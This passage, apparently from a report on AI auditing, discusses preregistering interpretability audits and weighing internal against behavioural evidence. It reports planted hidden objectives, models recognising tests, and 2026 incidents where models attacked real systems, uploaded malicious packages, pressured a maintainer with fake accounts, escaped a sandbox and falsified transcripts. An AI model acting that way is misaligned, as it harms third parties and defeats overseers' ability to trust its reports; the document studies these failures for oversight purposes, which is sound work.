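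These concerns justify withholding some details, but not the basic figures. The fictional developer could publish the number of searches it ran and their detection rates without revealing its model's weights or the exact cases its probe missed. It could give those cases to an auditor in confidence. Even then, the auditor would have to trust the developer's list of searches, unless the developer had recorded its plans before it saw any results.

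## What does it take to preregister an audit of a model's internals?

The fictional developer told its board about one deception probe and one feature search. The board can't tell whether the team ran only these two analyses or picked the two most reassuring out of fifty. Preregistration is meant to settle such questions. Before seeing any results, researchers write down their hypotheses, methods and decision rules, and deposit them somewhere that records the date and prevents later edits, so that readers can compare the plan with the report.

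### What preregistration prevents

Suppose the developer's model is deceptive, and the team could reasonably use any of five probes, which differ in their layer and training prompts. Each has a 60% chance of flagging the model. If the probes are independent, all five flag it only 8% of the time (0.6^5). In the other 92% of cases, at least one probe fails to flag the model, and the team could report that one.

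The team could truthfully report that this probe has a 60% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate. A board member who started with a 10% chance of deception would then calculate that the chance had fallen to 4.7%. But if the team always reports a quiet probe when it has one, the chance has only fallen to 9.3%, so the finding is almost worthless. The 9.3% figure assumes that the probes are independent. Real probes would agree more often, which would make the problem smaller.

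This can happen even when everyone is honest. A team that gets an alarm at layer 20 may look for a fault in the probe, find one, and switch to layer 24. It would not have looked for the fault if there had been no alarm.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards an arbitrary number seen earlier. Combining nine models with different system prompts, questions, ways of presenting the number and rules for outliers gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1, on a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3–0.6. A researcher could have picked versions that supported almost any conclusion. Studying a model's internals adds more choices, such as the layer and the probe's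 training data.

### What to fix in advance

Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding responses, the main outcome and the decision rule. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, because they may have registered the version that happened to work. An audit of a model's internals needs a few more items. The fictional developer could deposit this plan:

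| Item | The developer's plan | What the team can no longer do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The search finds no sign that the model deceives users in customer-service conversations | Reword the claim to fit the results |
| Model | The exact weights intended for release; if they change, the team repeats the search | Report a search of an earlier version |
| Methods | One probe, trained with a named pair of instructions at layer 30, and 30,000 SAE features from the same layer | Switch to a quieter layer |
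| Prompts | 300 real conversations, which an outside auditor picks at random after receiving the plan | Choose easy conversations |
| Thresholds | The probe raises an alarm above the score that 1% of known harmless conversations exceed; a feature counts if it passes a correction for 30,000 tests on one labelled dataset and holds up on a second | Raise the threshold until the alarms stop |
| Stopping rule | The search ends after 300 conversations, whatever they show | Stop early or keep going, depending on the results |
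| Evidence against the claim | Eight or more probe alarms, or one flagged conversation in which two reviewers independently find deception | Explain the alarms away |
| Track record | The results of the same search on 20 models with planted deception and 20 without | Quote the detection rate of a different search |
| Plan holder | The auditor, who records the date and publishes the plan with the results | Edit the plan afterwards |

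The limit of eight alarms comes from the threshold's false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, 300 honest conversations should produce about three alarms, and would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time.

A timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the team hadn't already seen the results. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that they have not begun collecting data, though Vaccaro accepts that this doesn't guarantee they are telling the truth. A developer always has its own model's weights and could rehearse the whole audit in private, so the auditor should pick the conversations after receiving the plan. If the developer wants to keep the plan secret during the audit, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone edited it.

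### How to log changes

Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, call preregistration "a plan, not a prison". Researchers may depart from the plan if they report and justify each change. Besançon and colleagues say they have often had to depart from their own plans.

The plan should also specify how any deviation from it will affect the claims. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four preregistered studies of a language model, uses a very strict rule under which any recorded deviation reduces every claim in a study to "descriptive only". One deviation triggered the rule, so the paper gives no verdicts for its fourth study. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), on how different models represent the same things, instead labels an analysis exploratory if it had no decision rule fixed in advance, and post hoc if the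 researchers wrote the tested statement after seeing the result. It also lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including the failures.

For an audit, it matters most whether the team had seen any results when it made the change. The fictional developer's log might contain two entries:

| Change | Reason | Had the team seen results? | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use layer 31 instead of layer 30 | The software can't save activations from layer 30 | No | The claim can stand, but the team repeats the trial on the 40 test models |
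| Drop two of nine probe alarms | In both conversations, the user was quoting a film | Yes | The team reports both counts, and the result still counts against the claim |

The second change may well be sensible, but it also lowers the count from nine to seven, just below the limit, so the board should see it.

### Two predictions that failed

In 2026, a researcher preregistered a small audit of this kind on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researcher hypothesized that a trained model's activations contain a piece of information only if the model needs it to predict the next token. Tracing a path through a maze requires the current cell and the destination, but not the starting cell. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained one, and saved this prediction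 in a public code repository before training the model. The probe's accuracy was about 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of about 0.15, so the prediction failed.

The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow models to carry forward information that appears directly in their input, and registered two predictions about web-server logs. The first, that the probe would detect the size of the first request, was correct. The second was that the probe would not detect a running count of large responses, which the model would have to compute. This prediction failed by a wide margin, as the probe did detect the count, with a gap of 0.29, or 0.22 after a check for a simpler explanation.

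Without the public record, the researcher could have presented the weaker hypothesis as the original one and reported only its successful test. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), another study of small transformers, argues for setting numerical thresholds in advance for the same reason. A claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper attributes three of its most useful results to such failures.

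### What happens when other sciences register studies

The best evidence comes from registered reports, a stricter form of preregistration. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and promises to publish the paper whatever the results, if they follow the plan. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval. Researchers may still add exploratory analyses.

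*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and also found that registered reports supported fewer of their hypotheses.

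Most scientists think parapsychologists are studying effects that don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of parapsychology tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. *Registered reports*, an analysis of a parapsychology journal, found that 8.4% of 131 tests in registered reports were significant, which is compatible with chance, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in other papers.

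None of these comparisons proves that registration caused the difference. Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and they may prefer the format for ideas they doubt or for repeating other people's studies. A lower share of positive results also doesn't show that the results are more accurate.

Preregistration may do much less without a journal's promise to publish. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report more null results, but one of the three studies cited for this found no such difference. It compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered, and found positive results in 69% of the preregistered studies and 68% of the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 participants versus 116), and more of them had a sample size calculated in advance (55% versus 23%).

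Psychologists usually hope for a positive result, whereas a developer auditing its own model usually hopes to find nothing. If registration makes the hoped-for result less common in audits too, developers that register should report more alarms than those that don't. Nobody has tested this. The developer's board could at least copy the promise to publish by committing, before the audit, to release the result whatever it is.

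### Anthropic's blind auditing game

The closest practice in AI is to test auditors on a model with a known problem. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. The trainers invented 52 biases for reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and taught the model about them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why. It then exploited others without further training.

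The four teams knew nothing about the model's training. They could chat with the model, write the start of its answers, and use SAEs, but their access to the model and its training data varied. After an open-ended search, they learned about one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded after finding the few training documents that described the biases. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

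In the game's best result, a single researcher used SAE features to find the crucial documents in 90 minutes. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to the same prompt worked equally well, so the result was weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed. If the organisers had named this baseline in advance, they would have known from the start to compare the two methods.

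SAEs did have an advantage when the researchers started from a behaviour. If the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for similar text would find only recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic concluded that its work did not show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the results of four teams.

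### Later benchmarks with planted behaviours

Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and used one of two kinds of training to stop each model from confessing. These combinations produced 56 models, and the agent audited each one 16 times with each set of tools.

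The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the audited model. The best tool, which needed no access to internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write the beginnings of many texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. One of these tools, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to things they hadn't done.

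SAEs looked most useful on one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. With SAEs, the agent's successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, although it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that didn't use internals. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so SAEs might help less on a model that wasn't used in development.

A developer can't use any of these percentages as the detection rate of its own search. The agent knew that all 56 models had a planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. Without any models free of planted behaviour, the benchmark also can't measure a false alarm rate. The result also depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that changing only the source of the training data made the same behaviour easier or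 harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit a version of the model from Anthropic's game. The agent could find the hidden objective without any training data when it used natural language autoencoders, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the researchers read activations at a layer where earlier research had located a relevant feature. The output of autoencoders at a later layer included specific biases, but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and would have to register several layers and report the results from all of them.

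### How blinding differs from preregistration

Preregistration stops a team from changing its methods or standards in response to what it finds, while blinding keeps the team from knowing the answer during the search. A team can do either without the other. A blinded team could run 50 analyses and report only the best one, and a team that knows the answer could register a plan designed to find it.

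The teams in the auditing game could safely improvise because the trainers knew the right answer and graded the reports against it. Nobody knows the answer in an audit of a real model, so a team that improvises can't find out afterwards whether it fooled itself. The fictional developer should run a blind trial on the 40 test models and fix its rules before searching the real one.

### Can exploratory research on a deadline be preregistered?

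No developer or outside evaluator is publicly known to have preregistered an interpretability audit of a deployed model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their findings from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 as case studies.

One of those case studies shows why researchers might object to a fixed plan. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The researchers would not have thought to register a search for that. Developers also have little time between finishing a model and releasing it, and a rushed plan may be a bad one.

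Others argue that preregistration is pointless when experiments are so easy to run that anyone can repeat them. Vaccaro replies that this ease makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions without leaving a trace. On the worry about exploration, Vaccaro says researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results exploratory and then test the important ones in a separate, registered study.

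In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated scores for explanations of neurons, the researchers ran a pilot on 40 neurons, then wrote down the wording for three possible outcomes before extending the study to 400. They also list the analyses they did not preregister.

The developer could split its audit in the same way. It would explore earlier versions of the model during training, deposit the plan, and run only the registered search on the final version. Vaccaro's template allows the plan to include conditional steps. For example, if the probe does badly on known lies in the final version, the team retrains it with the same settings before looking at any of the 300 conversations. Preparing the 40 test models would probably take much longer than writing the plan, but the developer needs them anyway to measure its detection rate.

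A team that happens to find an alarming feature shouldn't wait for a registered study before investigating it. Anthropic's researchers didn't need one to recognise faulty training data. Preregistration matters more for reassuring results, because a team that explores freely can nearly always find some analysis that shows nothing alarming. A developer with time to register only one thing should register the search it plans to cite as a reason to release the model.

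## How should internal and behavioural evidence be shown together?

The fictional developer's board will read the search of the model's activations alongside the results of ordinary behavioural tests. If the two stand in separate chapters, each board member has to work out alone whether they support each other. A simple remedy is a table with one row for each safety claim:

| Claim | Behavioural result | Main weakness | Internal result | Main weakness | Do they agree? |
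| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model does not deceive users | It passed the deception test, with no false reports in 200 simulated conversations | Half of deceptive models pass too | The probe and feature search flagged nothing | The search missed 8 of 20 models with planted deception | Yes, but both may miss the same models |
| The model gives the true answer when a user suggests a wrong one | It did so on 388 of 400 questions | Factual questions only | Ablating 40 heads cut its preference for the true answer by 75% | The heads may only retrieve facts | Yes |
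| The model behaves in tests as it does in real use | It never wrote that it might be in a test | It may recognise a test without writing so | Descriptions of its activations mention a test in 30 of 200 test conversations and 2 of 200 real ones | The descriptions sometimes invent things | No |

The 388 correct answers already show how often the model resists a wrong suggestion. The second row's finding about the heads helps explain how it does so but doesn't make that result any more reliable, so the row is less impressive than it looks. The third row matters most because it casts doubt on the behavioural result in the first.

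A model's answers to questions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) belong in the behavioural columns because they are outputs, even though people often describe them as what the model was thinking. The developer should also list what the model did separately from what it wrote, since the two can differ.

### What each combination justifies

Suppose that half of deceptive models and 95% of honest ones would pass the behavioural test. As before, the internal search flags 60% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones, and the board starts with a 10% chance of hidden deception. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, 10,000 such models would divide like this:

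| Behavioural test | Internal search | Deceptive models | Honest models | Chance of deception | What to do next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | Quiet | 200 | 7,695 | 2.5% | Accept the claim provisionally, keep monitoring, and check whether both methods miss the same models |
| Passed | Alarm | 300 | 855 | 26% | Withhold the claim, find out what set off the alarm, and repeat the test in a more realistic form |
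| Failed | Quiet | 200 | 405 | 33% | Act on the failure, and find out why the search was quiet |
| Failed | Alarm | 300 | 45 | 87% | Stop the release, use the internal finding to look for a cause, and check any fix with new tests |

When the results conflict, the chance of deception is well above the board's initial 10%, whichever method flagged the model. A reassuring result therefore doesn't cancel a worrying one. But about three-quarters of the models that pass the test and are flagged by the search are honest, so an internal flag alone justifies investigating a model but not concluding that it is deceptive.

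In these figures, a failed test counts as fallible evidence of something hidden, but some failures require no such inference. If the model deleted a customer's records and denied it, the developer knows what it did, and a negative probe result doesn't excuse it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Passing the behavioural test lowers the chance of deception from 10% to about 5.5%, and finding nothing in the internal search lowers it further to about 2.5%. The second reduction assumes that the search still catches 60% of the deceptive models that pass the test. If the search only repeats what the test showed, the chance stays at 5.5%. A board that sees two reassuring cells can't tell whether the chance is 5.5% or 2.5%.

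The developer can find out by running both methods on the same test models and reporting the results jointly. Suppose ten of the 20 models with planted deception pass the behavioural test. The search flagged 12 of the 20, but those 12 could be distributed in very different ways:

- If it flagged six of the ten that passed, the methods look independent and the remaining chance is 2.5%.
- If it flagged all ten that failed and only two that passed, the remaining chance is 4.9%.
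- If it flagged all ten that passed and only two that failed, it is much more useful than a detection rate of 60% suggests, because it catches the models that the behavioural test misses.

Ten models are too few for a precise estimate. Catching six of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 31–83%, so the chance of deception would be between about 1% and 4%. Even this rough estimate would be better than assuming independence without saying so.

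One piece of evidence can easily look like two. In 2026, for example, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise whose instructions said it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later ran the transcript through a language-model monitor designed to detect sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when researchers removed it. A reader who treated the model's explanation and the monitor's low flag rate as separate reassurances would have counted the explanation twice.

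### When good scores come from a model that recognises tests

In 2025, internal evidence changed how Claude Sonnet 4.5's good test scores could be interpreted. The model was skilled at recognising tests, which made it hard to tell whether it behaved well only because it was being observed, as Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts. When researchers subtracted the direction linked to test recognition, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

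Researchers can get a direction in a model's activations by comparing two prompts. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, one prompt stated that the model was being tested and the other was a matched control. The researchers took the difference between the activations on the two prompts at every layer, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations during a test.

The 0% alone supports the claim that the model doesn't misbehave. Shown with the 8%, it supports only the narrower claim that the model doesn't misbehave in these tests when it can detect that it is being tested. Neither figure is the rate in real use, because the 0% comes from a model that had detected it was being watched, and the 8% comes from an altered model, which nobody deploys, in scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour. Altering activations can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so a report should include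 the result of subtracting a random direction of the same size. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the model's good behaviour under observation wasn't malicious, but neither percentage can establish its motive.

### How the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 checked its readings

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. Nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a scenario for a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known answers to check their measurement against. They instead checked whether it moved in the expected direction when it should.

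They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions, and the researchers counted the transcript as showing recognition if any of the 50 did. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. They then made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** The method flagged two of 50 real coding transcripts, both of which turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took that 4% as approximate noise. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.
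- **Altered activations.** On six evaluations, adding the testing direction raised the measured rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **More realistic prompts.** When the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were small enough to be chance.

This is good evidence that the method picks up something related to test recognition, but the percentage itself means little, because sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would probably have raised it. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own written reasoning did, because the randomly sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for comparisons. The invented developer's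 third row therefore shows the rate in tests next to the rate in real use.

The researchers also looked for independent support for individual readings. In one case, a user asked for a sum whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so the user was misinformed whatever the model intended. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, made with a different method, also showed the model drawing more strongly on an earlier answer ending in 91 than on the tool's result. The graph supports the account of where the answer came from, but it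 gives much less support to the more comforting conclusion that the model had not planned to deceive.

The researchers also edited descriptions to check whether the model's behaviour changed to match. In one test, they asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This increased odd answers more than adding a random direction did. A similar edit, replacing the planned rhyme "rabbit" with "mouse", worked only about half the time.

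These checks are necessary because the descriptions make false claims about the text being read "at a substantial rate", as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it. Broad themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones a safety report would cite. A table should therefore mark these claims as uncorroborated until another method supports them.

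### What Mythos 5 did, and what it may have known

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed the PyPI incident and two others, and said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, writing that it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was more careful in August when it described a separate incident in its own tests. It listed 19 actions against third parties but said it was not yet sure when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

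Anthropic's September assessment contains something close to a side-by-side table. It rates each of three models on three points, with colours from green to red. Mythos 5 gets red both for ignoring strong evidence that its surroundings were real and for disregarding whether that mattered. It gets orange because interpretability evidence "weakly suggests" that its statements did not reflect its internal state. An unnamed research model also has an interpretability rating, but Claude Opus 4.7 has only behavioural ones. Anthropic calls the ratings subjective and explains the limits of each method in a separate section, so someone who sees only the table would miss those limits.

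The behavioural evidence against Mythos 5 is strong. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this at only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment just before it committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

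The internal evidence is much weaker. The model referred to its environment as simulated at 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), natural language autoencoders produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It found activations associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Both results support the same conclusion, but Anthropic treats neither as decisive.

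Another result shows how internal evidence can depend on behaviour. When the model told researchers that its actions were harmless, the descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the descriptions may simply have summarised an argument for continuing that the model was writing. In a control on the unnamed model, the researchers found the sign in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would not attack a real target but carried on with the task, and found no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. The control is weaker than it seems, because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing that a description could summarise.

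### Faults in the behavioural column

Listing a probe's weaknesses next to a test score with none listed would be unfair, as the incident in AISI's own tests shows. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

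Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack for AISI, with a simulator in place of the internet. They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the code, then edited the summary the model used as a record of its earlier work. Each edit added a sign that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

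A developer would have reported a reassuring behavioural result if it had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack, but an alarming one if it had let the model continue. The result also depends on how the question is worded. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said this would cause harm, but the mismatch was clear in three when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

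Test recognition also affects comparisons between models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often, and they think Claude Opus 5.5 may have done well partly because it suspected an alignment test. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it simulated the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the models had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake.

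Anthropic also warns that these rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. Because language models classified most of the results, Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates.

Another weakness of replays is that they give other models a history those models didn't write. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's October assessment, Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays from one point in its own transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The other models might never have reached that point themselves, or might have behaved worse after reaching it in their own way.

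The most serious fault may lie in a situation nobody tested. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A good behavioural score means only that the test found no problem in the situations it covered, so it needs the same statement of scope as a probe that detects nothing.

When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour loses more weight as evidence than its bad behaviour does, because it may not behave as well when it doesn't suspect a test. If it misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real, it may be wrong about that, as Mythos 5 was. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

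### Which evidence should prevail?

Anthropic says its incident team relies most on models' chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Interpretability results are more sensitive to technical choices and leave more room for interpretation. A board also has a practical reason to give more weight to what models write, because its members can read a transcript themselves but have to take a description of activations on trust.

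Internal evidence is useful because a model's account of itself may be wrong or dishonest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their descriptions of activations to a follow-up question such as "Is this a test?" The question lets the model connect clues it had not connected while acting, and it relies on the model to answer honestly. They speculate that a description based on a single activation is less prone to both problems.

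Mythos 5's answers support their concern. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. When it acknowledged some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retreated from that acknowledgement in 56% of cases.

These arguments mostly concern what models say about themselves, and neither is a reason to discount what a model did. Behavioural evidence should take precedence over internal evidence when the claim is about an action. But a worrying internal finding can be reason enough to withhold a reassuring conclusion about untested situations, or about why a model behaved well, especially if a second method supports the finding.

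An internal search that finds nothing should get much less weight. In Anthropic's test with a planted hidden motive, auditing agents that had natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data found the motive in only 12–15% of attempts, though Anthropic reports that agents with other tools did so in less than 3%. If the fictional developer's search had a detection rate of 15%, then even with no false alarms, finding nothing would lower the chance of deception only from 5.5% to 4.7%.

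A developer should state in its registered plan how it will handle each kind of conflict between the columns, because without a rule it can favour whichever column is more comforting each time. The fictional developer has a conflict in its third row, where the descriptions suggest that the model often recognises tests. The team should rewrite the 200 test conversations to look like real ones and run the deception test again. If the model then makes false reports, the team has to withdraw the claim in the first row, whatever the probe and feature search found.

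## What do boards, auditors and regulators receive today?

Risk reports and system cards are the public documents closest to the fictional developer's table. They are far longer than the single sentence its board received, and they express much more doubt. But a reader can still struggle to tell how much a conclusion depends on evidence from inside the model, and what would change if that evidence were wrong.

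### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings (models acting against their developers' intentions where they could do great harm), AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates the danger from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

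Anthropic breaks the misalignment argument into eight claims. Internal evidence matters most for the claim that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", because a problem that tests have missed might still show in a model's activations. Anthropic supports this claim with four sub-claims:

| Reason to doubt that such misalignment exists | Anthropic's wording |
| --- | --- |
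| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | "unlikely" |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | "somewhat unlikely" |
| The specific processes that trained these models | "somewhat unlikely" |
| The alignment assessment of these models | "unlikely" |

None of the headings in the misalignment section names interpretability. Interpretability findings probably enter through the alignment assessment, since Anthropic combined internal and behavioural evidence when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. A board member who learned that a probe was faulty therefore could not tell from the structure of the argument whether "unlikely" should become "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic could solve this by splitting the sub-claim in two, with separate ratings for the internal and behavioural evidence.

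The same sub-claim is largely a null finding, because Anthropic assessed the models and did not conclude that they were severely misaligned. Readers therefore need to know how often the same assessment would catch a severely misaligned model. An appendix has a section on how Anthropic evaluated its automated monitoring of internal use. None of the headings indicates a similar evaluation of searches of a model's internals, or any coverage or ablation results.

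The likelihood words matter because the argument combines them. People attach quite different numbers to words like "unlikely", so a reader should check the three pages of definitions in the misalignment section before converting them. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and takes "somewhat unlikely" to mean 30% and "unlikely" to mean 15%. If the four sub-claims draw on completely separate evidence, they lower the chance of misalignment to about 0.6%. If they all draw on the same evidence, the chance stays at 15%. For a reader who takes the words to mean 40% and 25%, the results would be 4.7% and 25%. A numerical range for each word would narrow these estimates, but readers would also need to know how much the evidence for the sub-claims overlaps.

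Anthropic lists four limitations of the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, by Kumari, reports that the company's ways of measuring this are not perfect. Some of those measurements come from activations, as in the audit of Opus 4.6, so a weakness in the internal evidence directly affects the behavioural evidence. "Not perfect" is honest, but readers could better judge how much to discount the measurements from a detection rate.

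### Behavioural evidence at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that look for ways to make a model misbehave. All three are behavioural, and the post doesn't mention interpretability. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6.2 cover, among other things, whether models get around restrictions, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

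OpenAI compares its tests with real use, which developers could also do for probes. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in production than in similar test cases. The researchers had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though its absolute scores didn't match production.

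Evidence from a model's internals can be missing even after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either.

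METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were small, but METR could not rule out better forgeries. Activations might have offered an independent check, but METR couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI told METR its own researchers couldn't either.

A word count doesn't show what the investigators considered, and they might not have learned much from the model's internals anyway. The incident involved a large model working through a long task in a complicated environment. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers judged that most of the methods then available did poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, including behaviour of this kind.

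### How far Anthropic's researchers rely on their own tools

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team turned from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that should produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

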